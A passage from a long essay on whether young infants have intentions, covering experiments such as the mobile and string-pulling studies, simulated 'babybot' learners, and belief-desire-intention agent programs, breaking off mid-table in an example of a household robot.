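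| II. Interactive necessity | An outside event activates the desire | A baby smiles when she sees a face |
| III. Action intent | The infant remembers the connection and acts to produce the event | A baby smiles to make a face appear |
| IV. Divergent intent | The agent chooses among several goals and several ways to reach them | Lewis's cat finds his lap covered in books and gets there by way of the desk |
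| V. Conscious intent | The agent is aware of its own intentions and can reconsider them | A person realises that she intended something she doesn't really wish to do |

Higher levels don't replace lower ones, so an adult still breathes at the first level while she plans her week at the fifth. Infants move up as their memories improve and as a general sense of good and bad divides into particular emotions, though Lewis admits that he hasn't fully explained these moves. He used the levels to interpret his own experiment, in which babies pulled a string to produce a picture and music. The fifth level requires a child to think about her own aims, which takes much more than the rudimentary first-person perspective that Baker attributes to infants.

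### Leaves, immune cells and emergence

Lewis says that a leaf intends to move towards the sun and that a T-cell, a kind of immune cell, intends to chase a foreign protein.

Attributing intentions to leaves is a serious drawback of Lewis's view. A leaf has a goal in the sense used here, because it tends towards the light from different starting positions. But it hasn't settled on doing so, because it never had an alternative. Lewis also holds that every goal contains an emotion or desire, and that this is what makes a goal-directed system intend anything. This is plausible for a baby even at the first level, where he describes the only two emotional states as feeling good and feeling bad, but it isn't plausible for a leaf. He could say that leaves have goals without feelings, but he would then lose his reason for calling those goals intentions.

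Lewis's levels also leave unsolved the difficulty he found in Piaget. At the second level an event sets off the baby's smile, and at the third she smiles to bring the event about. This is close to the change Piaget was trying to date. Lewis calls the third level the most problematic of the five, and he isn't sure that it is distinct from the second. Although he no longer has to explain how intention arises from nothing, he still has to explain how a baby goes from reacting to an event to trying to bring it about.

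The alternative is that a child can acquire a capacity she used to lack altogether. To explain how consciousness appears at the fifth level, Lewis follows the psychologist Julian Jaynes in comparing it to the wetness of water, which the hydrogen and oxygen in it lack. If consciousness can emerge in a child who didn't have it, it is hard to see why intention can't emerge in the same way.

The comparison with water shows only that new properties sometimes emerge, not how reaching does. *Perception, Action, and Intrinsic Motivation in Infants’ Motor-Skill Development* proposes that young infants have one space that they see and another that they feel and move in, and that goal-directed reaching begins when a hand happens to touch a target and connects the two. Sloan and Kelso (2024), in *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, likewise treat agency as something that infants discover.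 An accidental touch doesn't require an earlier intention to reach, but repeating it does seem to require an earlier desire, or something very like one, because a baby who didn't care about touching things would have no motive to do it again.

### Intending without knowing how

Bruner's view requires that people can intend an end without knowing the means, and adults often do. Bratman's woman has decided to visit her sister before she has chosen between the train and the car, and the man with the carbon copies intends to make ten at once without knowing whether he can.

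Both of them do know roughly what would count as doing it, though. A better comparison for a newborn is someone who has never wiggled her ears. She may badly want to. If we tell her to go ahead, she raises her eyebrows and pulls faces. We would probably say she intends to *try*, or to find out how, rather than to wiggle her ears. Even trying consists of things she can already do, such as pulling faces, which she treats as possible ways to move her ears.

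This suggests that a baby could intend to hold the rattle without the skill to do it, but only if she treats something she can do as a way of getting it. Bruner's account may meet this condition, because he wrote that the first intention contains minimal directions about means, which is more than none. If she doesn't connect thrusting out an arm with getting the rattle, saying that she wants it describes her just as well as saying that she intends to hold it.

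Early desire doesn't depend on any such connection. A baby shows it in how she responds to what she gets, whether or not she got it herself. A hungry newborn sucks eagerly at a nipple that she would turn away from when full, so something in her changes how much she values the nipple. Piaget's followers can accept this. They can call sucking for the sweet liquid a habit and still say that the baby likes the liquid, but not that she intends to get it.

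Evidence of early intention would have to show that an infant had settled on a goal. For instance, she might keep trying to get a rattle when a brighter toy appeared, or return to it after an interruption. Infants show little sign of this in their first weeks, and a newborn who simply followed her strongest desire at each moment would behave much as newborns do. The case for early desire is therefore much stronger than the case for early intention. If infants do have desires this early, they don't acquire them by becoming more capable, which counts against expecting machines to acquire desires just from more computing power.

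### Arm control in newborns

In *Development of Prospective Control of Reaching in Infants* (1992), Audrey van der Meer describes an experiment with twelve babies aged between ten days and six weeks. They lay on their backs with strings attached to their wrists. The strings ran over pulleys to weights, equal to 10 or 25 per cent of the weight of an arm, that pulled their hands towards their feet. Each baby had her head turned to one side, so she could see only one hand. She kept that hand moving in the same region in spite of the weights. Her other hand was pulled towards her feet, and further with the heavier weight.

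Posture might have explained the difference, because newborns tend to hold the arm they are facing more stiffly than the other. Van der Meer therefore repeated the experiment with six other babies, using cardboard screens to hide both arms, and both hands sank. In a later experiment, newborns lay in the dark with a narrow beam of light passing over the nose or the chest, and they controlled the arm to keep the hand in the light. A fixed preference for one arm position can't easily explain this, since the beam wasn't always in the same place.

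The weights experiment led to an article in *Science* in 1995. AlphaGalileo's *Babies are born to learn* quotes van der Meer calling it the first evidence that newborns' movements are "already voluntary and intentional". *Early infant's use of visual feedback in voluntary reaching* gives a plainer description, that newborns compensate for a load on an arm they can see, and the result shows no more than that. The behaviour is goal-directed, because the hand stays in the same region under different loads, but a feedback loop between eye and arm would also produce it.

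The babies also succeeded in keeping the hand in view, so the experiment shows that ability begins earlier than people thought. It can't show that aims come before ability.

A similar caution applies to *Prospective organization of neonatal arm movements*, in which Delafield-Butt, Freer and colleagues (2018) measured 480 arm movements by full-term newborns to find out whether newborns steer their movements in advance towards where they will end. The researchers regard this prospective control as a hallmark of intentionality, and describe it as moving the body to "where one wants to be". The wanting comes from their description, and measurements of speed and position can't confirm it, since a lift also slows down before it reaches the right floor.

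### Aims that outrun ability

Movements that head towards a target but miss it would be better evidence for Bruner. Van der Meer reports one such case from George Butterworth and Brian Hopkins, who found in 1988 that newborns move a hand towards the mouth from many different starting positions. The hand only occasionally gets there, but the mouth anticipates its arrival before the hand starts to move, which indicates that the mouth is the destination. This may be a single evolved routine, like swallowing, but Bruner's account also predicts movements that have a destination and usually miss it.

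Reaching for objects is more controversial. In 1970 Thomas Bower and his colleagues reported that 70 per cent of newborns' arm extensions towards a small object came within five degrees of it. Bower later added that the babies touched the object 40 per cent of the time. They also cried more when they reached for an illusory object and found nothing there, which he took to show that they had meant to touch it. Other researchers failed to repeat these results. Claes von Hofsten made more careful three-dimensional measurements in 1982 and found that newborns' hands came closer to an object when they were looking at it than when they weren't. According to *Early influence of auditory stimuli on upper-limb movements in young human infants*, there is still no consensus on when infants begin to reach intentionally.

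Von Hofsten's result counts against the idea that reaching gets all its direction from lucky touches. It fits a hypothesis in *Mapping the feel of the arm with the sight of the object* that vision determines where the hand should go and the infant gradually learns to bring it there. But a built-in link that turns the arm roughly towards whatever the infant is looking at would also produce this result, even if the infant didn't want to get anything.

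Poor control of posture can also hide what young infants can do. Some who can't yet hold up their heads will aim an arm at a toy, but only if someone supports them firmly.

The best support for early intention comes a few months later. Claxton reports von Hofsten's finding that at 19 weeks a reach consists of several short, jerky movements, while by 31 weeks it consists of one large movement towards the object followed by a smaller, more precise one. At 19 weeks the infant seems to keep correcting her arm while the target stays the same, which is very close to Bruner's description of clumsy acts shaped by feedback. Nineteen weeks is also well before the age at which Piaget's infants first set out to get a result. But a loop that reduces the distance between hand and toy could also explain the corrections, so the finding supports Bruner's account without ruling out Piaget's.

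Infants also anticipate with their eyes before they can do so with their hands. Van der Meer followed two infants from 20 to 48 weeks as they tried to catch a moving toy that passed behind a small screen. At every age, they looked to where the toy would reappear before it got there. They began to move their hands ahead of time only later, when they also started to catch the faster toys. For a while, then, they apparently knew where the toy would be but couldn't get a hand there in time.

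By the end of the first year, how an infant reaches for an object can indicate what the infant will do next. Adults reach faster for a disk they are going to throw than for one they are going to fit into a tight container. Claxton looked for the same effect in 21 infants aged ten and a half months, who picked up a ball to throw it, fit it down a tube or just hold it. The infants reached faster before throwing than before fitting. Their reaches also took less time when they were going to do something with the ball than when they were only going to hold it. The ball was the same each time, so its appearance can't explain the difference.

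Claxton concludes that infants plan ahead at ten and a half months, although she couldn't fully reproduce the adult results. Another possible explanation is that babies get excited when playing a throwing game and do everything faster. Even if she is right, Piaget thought that infants start to act for an end at about that age. Her finding is good evidence that intention exists by then, but it gives Bruner's argument little support for the months before.

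### Intentions with no movement at all

Evidence from adults with brain injuries gives some support to the claim that infants have intentions that no behaviour shows. *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Owen and colleagues, 2006) describes a 23-year-old woman who, five months after a traffic accident, slept and woke but showed no sign of awareness. While she lay in a brain scanner, the researchers asked her at some points to imagine playing tennis and at others to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. The first request produced activity in an area involved in planning movements, and the second in areas involved in finding one's way around. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns. Owen and colleagues took her cooperation to be a clear act of intention. Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically, but it continued for thirty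 seconds, until the researchers told her to rest, and an automatic response to a word should fade sooner.

Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested 241 patients who made no visible response to commands. Brain recordings showed that 60 of them, a quarter, were following the commands. The recordings showed the same for only 43 of 112 patients who could respond visibly. The method evidently misses many people who can follow commands, so the true proportion among the unresponsive patients may be higher than a quarter.

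These patients show that a person can intend something while her body shows no sign of it, so we can't conclude that a newborn has no intentions just because she doesn't act on any. But the patients aren't evidence that newborns do have intentions. They had spent years intending things and understanding speech before their injuries cut them off from their muscles. A newborn is still developing both control of her muscles and whatever would form an intention, and the immaturity of either could explain her lack of purposeful movement.

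Researchers could not run the same test on a newborn. They could interpret the woman's scan because she understood their instructions, and because healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions could confirm what they had been imagining. A newborn can't follow instructions, and other newborns can't report what the patterns in their brains mean. Being unable to rule out a hidden intention isn't enough to establish one, or we would have to attribute one to Lewis's leaf too.

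## Experiments on infant control, and simulated babies that behave the same way

A three-month-old can rarely get hold of a rattle, but she can kick. If kicking makes something interesting happen, she can show what she is after without using her hands. Psychologists have relied on this idea since the late 1960s, and much of the evidence on whether young infants know that they can make things happen comes from experiments of this kind.

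### The mobile and the ribbon

In 1969 Carolyn and David Rovee published an experiment in which a ribbon ran from a baby's leg to a mobile above her crib. Each kick shook the mobile, and a harder kick shook it more. Infants of two or three months soon kick more than they did before the experimenter tied the ribbon. Researchers often say an infant has learnt the connection once she kicks at one and a half times her earlier rate.

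The extra kicking could simply be excitement at seeing the mobile move. Some experimenters therefore add a control group whose mobile moves just as often but at random. If the infants with the ribbon still move more, they are responding to the contingency, the dependable relation between their own movement and the mobile's. Comparing limbs is another check, because excitement should make both legs kick more.

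In *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm*, Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2025) regard the results of both checks as reliable. Infants who control the mobile move more than infants who don't, and by five or six months they move the connected limb more than their other limbs, often within the first minute. A third finding is less reliable. When the experimenter disconnects the mobile, infants sometimes move the connected limb even more for a short while before slowing down. A temporary increase in an action just after it stops producing its usual effect is called an extinction burst.

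### Pulling a string for a song

A striking rise of this sort comes from the experiment Lewis used to illustrate his five levels of intention. In *Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants*, Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan (1990) describe testing 80 infants, 20 each at two, four, six and eight months. A string connected a cuff on each infant's wrist to a switch. For 48 infants, each pull briefly turned on a slide of a smiling baby and a recording of children singing the *Sesame Street* theme. The other 32 were yoked controls, who saw and heard just as much but at times unrelated to their pulling.

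The session began with a two-minute baseline, in which the experimenters measured how much each infant normally moved her arm. In the learning phase, pulling worked, and every infant with control learnt the connection within three minutes. Pulling then stopped working for two minutes (the extinction phase) before working again for three minutes.

When pulling stopped working, the infants pulled 154 per cent more often than in the learning phase and 376 per cent more often than at baseline. An infant who made 10 pulls in a given period at baseline would make about 19 while pulling worked and about 48 after it stopped working. When the song came back, the rate returned to what it had been in the first learning phase. The controls' rate didn't change from phase to phase. The pattern was much the same at every age; the rate rose 344 per cent from baseline to extinction at two months and 393 per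 cent at eight.

The researchers also filmed the infants' faces and classified the brows, eyes and mouth frame by frame. Joyful expressions increased during learning, disappeared in extinction and came back with the song. Angry expressions followed the opposite pattern, and infants who looked angrier tended to pull more. About 40 per cent of the infants lasted through a second round of extinction and learning, and they showed the same changes.

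The free arm provides the clearest evidence that the infants were not simply thrashing about. At first both arms moved. During learning, the arm with the string moved more and the free arm moved less. In extinction, only the arm with the string sped up.

Lewis argues that simple association can't explain why pulling increased without the song. If the song had merely strengthened a habit of pulling, the habit might have continued for a while, but it shouldn't have grown. A defender of association can add that losing a reward causes frustration, which makes the baby pull harder. Lewis replies that the theory then needs so many additions that it is no longer simple.

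He is right that habit alone doesn't predict the rise. But it is reasonable to add frustration, since the infants looked angry, though researchers have questioned how well a baby's face reveals a particular emotion. If frustration boosts whichever movement the infant has just learnt, it also explains why only one arm sped up. On this account the baby likes the song and reacts to losing it, but she need not intend to bring it back.

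When the slides stopped, the control infants pulled no more than before. This is evidence against the possibility that the other infants pulled more only because they no longer had slides to watch and so had more time to pull.

The study has two other weaknesses. The effect came back after only two minutes, so nobody could see whether the rise would have faded on its own, as an extinction burst should. Later researchers also found that infants begin to favour the connected limb reliably at five or six months, which makes such precise behaviour at two months surprising.

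### The babybot

In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and three colleagues built a simulated infant, the "babybot", to test how little a baby would need to behave like the infants in the mobile experiment. Spisak and colleagues describe it as having four limbs, each at the top, middle or bottom of its range. At each step a limb can move up, move down or hold still, and one limb moves the mobile. The babybot tends to repeat movements that produce an effect, but it cannot represent or predict what a movement will lead to.

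In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) wrote a similar program simple enough to follow by hand. Each limb starts with a probability of 0.2 of moving at any step. When a limb moves, the program raises that limb's probability of moving by 1 per cent if the mobile responds and lowers it by 0.5 per cent if the mobile doesn't.

The connected limb gains every time it moves. Another limb gains only when it happens to move at the same time as the connected one. If the limbs move independently, this happens at first in a fifth of its movements, so its average change per movement is

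0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 per cent.

The simulated baby's rule doesn't distinguish movements that cause the mobile to move from those that merely coincide with its motion. Even so, the connected limb becomes more active while the other three slow down, so it looks to an onlooker as if the baby has worked out which leg moves the mobile. Once the connected limb moves more than a third of the time, the other limbs' movements coincide with the mobile's so often that they start to become more active too, though more slowly.

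Extra movement in the connected limb is weak evidence that an infant represents causes, because a program that represents no causes also produces it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the movement is nearly as likely if the infant doesn't represent causes as if it does. This doesn't show that infants learn the way the babybot does.

Zaadnoordijk's team wanted to know whether infants have a sense of agency, meaning that they experience or represent themselves as the cause of an effect. The team held that this requires a causal action-effect model, an internal representation that one's own movement causes the effect. They therefore looked for behaviour that the babybot couldn't produce, and found it in the extinction burst, an increase in movement after the mobile is disconnected. Under a rule like Xu and Triesch's, the probability of moving can only fall after disconnection, because no movement has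 any effect. A baby who expects the mobile to respond might well kick harder when it doesn't, either to get it going again or to check whether kicking still works.

The argument has a gap, because other programs without a causal model might succeed where this one fails. For example, a program could boost a movement whenever its usual effect is missing. It would have to store what usually follows the movement, which the babybot doesn't do, but it still wouldn't represent the movement as the cause.

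### Looking for the burst in the brain

If infants kick harder because they expected an effect, their brains should also register its absence. In *From Movement to Action*, Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius describe a study that looked for both the harder kicking and the brain response. The researchers invited 65 infants, on average just under four months old, and fitted them with motion sensors on all four limbs and an EEG cap to record their brains' electrical activity. For two minutes the infants saw a still picture of a toy mobile. For the next three and a half minutes, the picture wiggled and made a sound whenever they moved one particular arm. Then it stayed still for another two minutes.

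The researchers compared the brain's responses to arm movements in the first and last phases. In both phases the picture did not respond to the infant's movements, so a difference should reflect what she had learnt in between, although she was also more tired by the end. They looked for a mismatch negativity, a dip in the signal when something unexpected happens. At this age it should come 200 to 350 milliseconds after the movement.

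As a group, the infants showed neither sign. The 36 who got through the middle phase moved more and more while moving worked, but showed no evidence of a burst afterwards. Only 22 infants had enough usable EEG data, and on average they showed no significant dip.

The researchers then divided the infants by whether the signal went down or up in that time window. Those whose signal went down moved the trigger arm more than the other arm, both while it controlled the picture and afterwards, and had a more pronounced burst of movement in that arm. The two groups were similar in age, and their overall movement had increased equally fast while the picture responded.

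Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius conclude that some infants of this age build a causal action-effect model and others don't. The evidence is thin. They divided a small sample after the overall result was negative, and they put every infant in one of two groups, even those whose signal hardly moved. They divided the infants because the response to an unexpected event changes from a rise in the signal to a dip between two and six months. But this change means that some infants whose signal rose may also have noticed the missing effect, with a less mature response.

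*Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* describes another EEG study, in which Marlene Meyer and Sabine Hunnius found that three-month-olds' brains respond differently to events the infants produce themselves and to irregular events from outside. This could mean that the infants recognise their own effects, or only that they can predict those effects better.

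### A monkey that answers back

Babies can also influence the world with their voices. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) placed 30 infants aged five to six months in front of a plush monkey. An experimenter first showed the infants how the monkey worked. For the next three minutes, the monkey repeated whatever sounds the infants made and moved its head. Then the experimenter, hidden behind a curtain, switched it off for two and a half minutes.

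The infants vocalised more and more while the monkey responded to them. After it fell silent, their vocalising seemed to rise and then fall, as in a burst, but the pattern wasn't statistically significant. In an earlier study by Venditti and colleagues, seven-month-olds who had just learnt that their voices produced a response did vocalise more when the response stopped.

Diprossimo and colleagues excluded another 25 infants, 24 of them because fussing or crying ended the session early. The researchers kept an infant only if she lasted at least a minute after the monkey fell silent, and they didn't count crying as vocalising. A baby who protested loudly at once would have been excluded, although she might have had the strongest expectation of an answer. The study also had no group for whom the monkey spoke at random times, so some of the increase while it answered may just reflect infants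 getting used to a strange toy.

### Trouble in the laboratory

Effects other than the burst are also hard to reproduce. In *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (2021), Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues point out that most of the classic experiments took place in infants' homes, where typically 0 to 5 per cent of the infants dropped out. In one laboratory study that used a similar procedure, 70 per cent had dropped out by the final phase. In another, the researchers rejected 153 of 207 infants (74 per cent). Infants in such studies cried, sucked their fingers, rolled over or became drowsy.

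These losses can distort the results. Infants who sit through a whole session may be calmer and more attentive than most, so their behaviour may not be typical of their age. The infants who stay also do not always show the effect. In one study, 11 of 29 three-month-olds never reached 1.5 times their baseline activity.

Tcaci Popescu and colleagues had earlier tested 104 infants aged four, six and eight months with a cartoon face that moved when one arm did. Overall, these infants didn't move their arms significantly more than controls whose cartoon moved independently of them, although their activity rose faster and they favoured the connected arm.

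The team then made the connection easier to notice. Infants wore a bracelet on each wrist, and a sharp movement of one arm made both bracelets light up and play tones. The effect was either on or off, and the infant had to move more and more sharply to trigger it. Six-month-olds now showed within the first minute that they had picked up the connection. Some earlier failures may therefore have been due more to the apparatus than to the babies, since a distant screen may be a poor place to show a baby what her arm has done.

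### Movement and stillness

Most of these studies count movements, but in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) also studied the pauses between them. They tracked the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months with motion-capture cameras. After a baseline with a still mobile, an experimenter made the mobile turn, taking care not to match the infant's movements. The infants then moved their feet 34 per cent less.

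If seeing the mobile move simply stimulated kicking, the babies should have moved more. Its movement could still be a reward, because a baby may hold still to watch something she would also kick to see.

Next, ribbons connected one foot to a sensor that turned the mobile. The infants typically moved for about three seconds and paused for about two. Sloan and colleagues argue that the pauses were as informative as the kicks. A baby who never stopped kicking couldn't tell whether the mobile was moving by itself. If the mobile stops whenever she does, she has evidence that she was moving it.

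But infants also froze when the experimenter turned the mobile. A baby who kicks, freezes when she sees the mobile move, and kicks again when it stops will alternate between movement and stillness. She may learn from this without intending to test anything.

Some infants became more active suddenly. One boy doubled his activity within a minute, while a girl was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. By the usual criterion, both had learnt the connection. Sloan and colleagues interpret a sudden jump as the moment when an infant discovers that he is in control, and they speak of conscious agency. The jump in foot movement is real, but it can't show that the infant was conscious of anything. Kelso, one of those colleagues, and Fuchs have also proposed a model in which the linked motion of limb and mobile shifts from one pattern to another without any reward, prediction or detection of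 a contingency.

After the experimenters removed the ribbons, the infants moved the foot 10.3 metres per minute, about the same as the 10.1 metres in their most active minute with the ribbons on. Sloan and colleagues think the infants were trying to recover the lost connection. But a slowly fading habit would look the same, because their movement stayed high without rising further and this phase lasted only about a minute and a half on average. In Xu and Triesch's version of the babybot, a failed movement lowers the probability of moving by only half as much as a successful one raises it.

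### Uncovering a picture by looking

Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Infants in Control*, doubt that a burst shows control. They cite a study in which kicking after disconnection didn't increase specifically in the connected leg, which looks more like frustration than an attempt to work the mobile. Lewis found the opposite with arms, so the evidence conflicts. Their criterion for control, in *Infants in Control*, is that infants adapt what they do when circumstances change. They tested eye movements, because infants can direct their eyes well before their arms.

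The study included 45 infants aged six to ten months. On each trial the infant saw a picture for five seconds. It showed two objects, either at the bottom left and top right or at the top left and bottom right. Coloured squares then covered the picture. Wherever the infant looked, a small piece of the cover disappeared, until she had uncovered a fifth of the picture or thirty seconds had passed. After that, looking had no effect for five seconds.

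The researchers scored each infant's looking as follows:

(time on quarters with objects − time on quarters without) ÷ total looking time

A score of 1 means that the infant looked only where the objects were, and 0 means that she had no preference. Infants looked more at the quarters that hid the objects, and they changed where they looked when the objects were in other quarters. In an earlier experiment of this type, infants could uncover the whole picture without aiming at any part of it, so their looking was weaker evidence of control.

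These results are good evidence that infants remember where the objects were and can direct their eyes there, but weaker evidence that they look *in order to* uncover the objects. People often look back at a place where they have just seen something interesting, and once part of a toy appears, it will attract the eye. Testing infants with a cover that stays in place wherever they look would help separate these explanations.

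Bednarski and colleagues distinguish control, which concerns how a movement comes about, from an infant's perception that she is in control. A baby could have control without perceiving it, and the researchers don't claim to have found a sense of agency.

### Simulated babies that predict

The babybot can't produce a burst because it makes no predictions, so the newer simulations add them. In Spisak and colleagues' 2025 model, a small neural network receives the activity of four limbs and the mobile's latest response. It outputs 600 muscle commands and a prediction of the mobile's next response. Many commands affect more than one limb, and random noise disturbs the movements, so the simulated baby has to learn to control both its limbs and the mobile.

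A table assigns each pattern of limb activity a level of interest, which rises when the network's prediction for that pattern is wrong and falls when it is right. The network favours the most interesting pattern. Training uses no rewards, and it makes the network's predictions more accurate while keeping its activity near a resting level.

The simulated babies moved the connected limb more, but not when the mobile responded at random. Sometimes they also showed a burst of movement after the limb was disconnected from the mobile. This makes sense because predictions that had been reliable suddenly failed, which made moving the limb interesting again. The team then removed parts of the model one at a time and found that it needed prediction, exploration, noise and realistic muscles to match the infants. Real babies might produce the same behaviour in some other way.

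*Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants* describes a separate project, in which Spisak, Benad and colleagues simulated a 1999 experiment by Rochat and Striano. Rochat and Striano gave infants a pacifier that played a tone when the infants pressed it hard enough. The pitch followed the pressure in one condition and was random in the other. Two-month-olds sucked differently in the two conditions, but newborns didn't.

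The researchers varied seven factors that might explain the difference, including strength, fatigue, noise and a preference for novelty. They used two models, one that learns by reinforcement and one that learns by reducing its own errors. In both, the key factor was how many past sounds the simulated baby could remember. So infants may begin to explore the effects of their actions at two months because their memory has improved, without having acquired a new kind of aim. Lewis makes a similar point about reaching for hidden objects, where better memory could also explain the change.

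### A simulated baby that learns causes

Xu and Triesch's own model is more ambitious. It works out which limb affects the mobile without starting from a rule that the mobile's movement is good. For each limb it compares what the mobile does after the limb moves with what the mobile does in general. If *a* is the limb's action and *m* is the mobile's movement, the causal score is

C = W₂(p(m | a), p(m)).

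W₂, the Wasserstein-2 distance, measures how far apart two distributions are. It arranges the values of each distribution from lowest to highest, pairs them off, and takes the square root of the average squared gap. In terms of the quantile functions q₁ and q₂, which give the value at each rank τ,

W₂ = √(∫₀¹ (q₁(τ) − q₂(τ))² dτ).

Suppose the mobile's movement is 5 whenever the connected leg moves and 0 otherwise, and the leg moves half the time. Overall, half the values are 0 and half are 5, but after the leg moves they are all 5. When the overall values are paired with those after the leg moves, half the pairs have a gap of 5 and the rest have none. The average squared gap is 12.5, and the score is its square root, about 3.5. For an arm that moves independently of the leg, the mix of 0s and 5s is the same whether the arm moves or not, so its score is 0. The simulated baby moves a limb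 more often when its score is high compared with the average.

This learner still doesn't produce a burst. When Xu and Triesch disconnected the mobile, the connected limb simply slowed down. They had to add a surprise term S, which is large when the mobile does something that the model has rarely seen after that action. The limb's score then becomes

C + αS,

where α sets how much surprise counts. Now the connected limb speeds up briefly after disconnection. With α at 10, a value they chose to fit published infant data, the simulated burst closely matches the real one.

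So a causal model isn't enough to produce a burst. It doesn't seem necessary either, since Spisak and colleagues get a burst from failed predictions and interest. Both successful models have a rule that a violated expectation leads to more movement. An infant who shows a burst probably expected something, but we can't tell from the burst whether she represented her kick as the cause.

Xu and Triesch make a better case for their model with experiments that nobody has yet done on infants. In one of these, the inverted case, the mobile moves by itself and stops when the baby moves one limb. Their version of the babybot moves that limb less, because its movements never bring the reward, and moves the other limbs more. The causal learner moves that limb more, because W₂ does not depend on direction, so the score in the example above would again be about 3.5.

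In the bimodal case, moving the limb makes the mobile swing unpredictably one way or the other. A rival model based on controllability, meaning that an action makes the outcome more predictable, fails here. The causal learner still detects that the limb makes a difference. Xu and Triesch argue that Spisak and colleagues' model might miss this link because its measure of prediction error can't handle such outcomes.

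The rival models don't find the connection here. If real babies don't either, that would count in the rivals' favour. Xu and Triesch acknowledge that their predictions need testing, and that they have reduced a baby's movements to on or off and everything she sees to a single number. They also haven't simulated a control group whose mobile moves at random.

It is also debatable how free the causal learner is of built-in preferences. It has no reward for a moving mobile, but its designers made it move whichever part of its body has an effect, and move more when surprised. That is rather like giving it a desire to have an influence. Perhaps babies have such a desire, but because it is built into the simulation, the simulation can't explain where it comes from.

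### From contingency to intention

Detecting a contingency requires very little. The babybot does it by changing its behaviour when an effect follows its movements. Having a causal model requires representing that the movement causes the effect, and having a sense of agency requires representing oneself as the one who caused it.

Many researchers have hoped to explain the sense of agency with the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of the command to predict the sensory feedback. It then compares the prediction with the actual feedback, and a match supposedly produces the feeling of having caused the event.

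Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius reply in *A match does not make a sense* that a match only lets a system sort events into those that fit its predictions and those that don't. Engineers have built robots that filter out their own sounds this way. Three-month-olds also look differently at live video of their own legs than at video of another baby's. To do this, neither the robot nor the infant has to represent an action as its own or as the cause of anything. A match may be a cue for adults that they caused something, but adults have other abilities that a baby or a robot may lack.

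Infants may also have more than one sense of agency to look for. In *What senses of agency can infants have?*, Zaadnoordijk, Hunnius and colleagues (2015) distinguish the experience of acting from the experience of willing, among others. These require different capacities, and infants may acquire them at different ages.

The table gives the simplest mechanism for each behavioural sign and a test that could distinguish it from a richer one. Researchers have already used the tests in the first and fourth rows. The others are possible experiments.

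| Sign | Simplest mechanism that produces it | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| More movement while the mobile responds | Excitement at a moving mobile | Give other infants the same amount of mobile movement at random |
| More movement in the connected limb | The babybot's rule of repeating what worked | Let the limb stop a mobile that otherwise moves by itself |
| Movement that stays high after disconnection | A habit that fades slowly | Leave the mobile disconnected for longer |
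| Extinction burst | General frustration | Check whether only the connected limb speeds up |
| Extinction burst in one limb only | A rule that boosts a learnt movement when its usual effect is missing | Play the song freely while pulling doesn't work, and see whether pulling drops |
| Brain response to a missing effect | A mismatch between predicted and actual input | Compare it with the response when an equally predictable effect that someone else caused goes missing |
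| Alternating movement and pauses | Freezing whenever the mobile moves | See whether the pauses continue once the mobile is familiar |
| Looking where objects are hidden | Looking back at a remembered place | Use a cover that doesn't come off |

These signs are still several steps short of showing intention. To show that infants have a causal model, researchers would need to find behaviour that depends on what causes what, not just on what tends to occur together. The inverted mobile is a promising start, but a baby might also pass that test by tending to repeat whatever makes a difference.

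An infant could have a causal model of the mobile's movement without representing herself as the cause. She might represent that a kick shakes the mobile much as she might represent that a draught shakes it. To have a sense of agency, she would also have to represent the kick as her own.

Even a sense of agency doesn't amount to intention. A man who knocks over a glass can feel that he caused the spill without having intended it. Conversely, a baby might intend to shake the mobile before she has any idea of herself as an agent, provided she treats kicking as a way of shaking it and has settled on doing so.

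None of these experiments offers a rival toy or interrupts the infants to test whether they have settled on a goal. Playing the song whether or not the infant pulls would also help. Infants who pull in order to hear it should then stop. If they carry on, they must be pulling for some other reason, such as habit or enjoyment of pulling.

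## How intention is defined and built in computer programs

Psychologists have to infer whether a baby has settled on a goal, but a programmer can write a program that keeps a list of the goals it has settled on, and then read the list. Computer scientists have built such programs since the 1980s. The best-known approach is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which implements Michael Bratman's account of intention as commitment to a partial plan. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes an early example, a mobile robot that stored its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly so that its program could reason about them and change them.

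### Why a program might need intentions

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why a program needs intentions as well as beliefs (information about the world) and desires (a list of objectives). A program with only beliefs and desires would always take the action it calculated to be best, which fails when the world changes about as fast as the program can calculate. Their example is a program that decides the order in which aircraft land. If it recalculates the order every time the wind shifts, it uses up time it needs for directing aircraft, and the wind may shift again before it finishes. Ordinary programs have the opposite fault of running to the end even if the result has become useless. Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the chosen course of action, which they call the system's intentions, and reconsider it only when something significant happens.

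They tested this at Sydney airport with a system called OASIS, in which up to 70 or 80 small programs ran at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The program in charge of the landing order kept to the order it had chosen until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still arrive on time, the program didn't recalculate.

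On this argument, an intention is a way of saving time, so a program that could recalculate everything instantly wouldn't need one for that purpose.

### A robot fetches a cup

Suppose that at 2:40 a household robot has one intention, to be on its charger by 3:00, and one unfulfilled desire, to have the floor mopped. It believes that there are cups in the kitchen cupboard and that the cupboard key is in a drawer, where "believes" means only that these items are in its list of beliefs. Then Ann asks it for a cup. The table follows the usual BDI cycle, as described by Rao and Georgeff and in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025).

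| Step | What happens | What changes in the robot's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Update beliefs | The microphone picks up Ann's request | New belief: Ann has asked for a cup |
| Generate options | The program lists what it could now pursue | New desire: Ann has a cup. Options: bring the cup, mop the floor |
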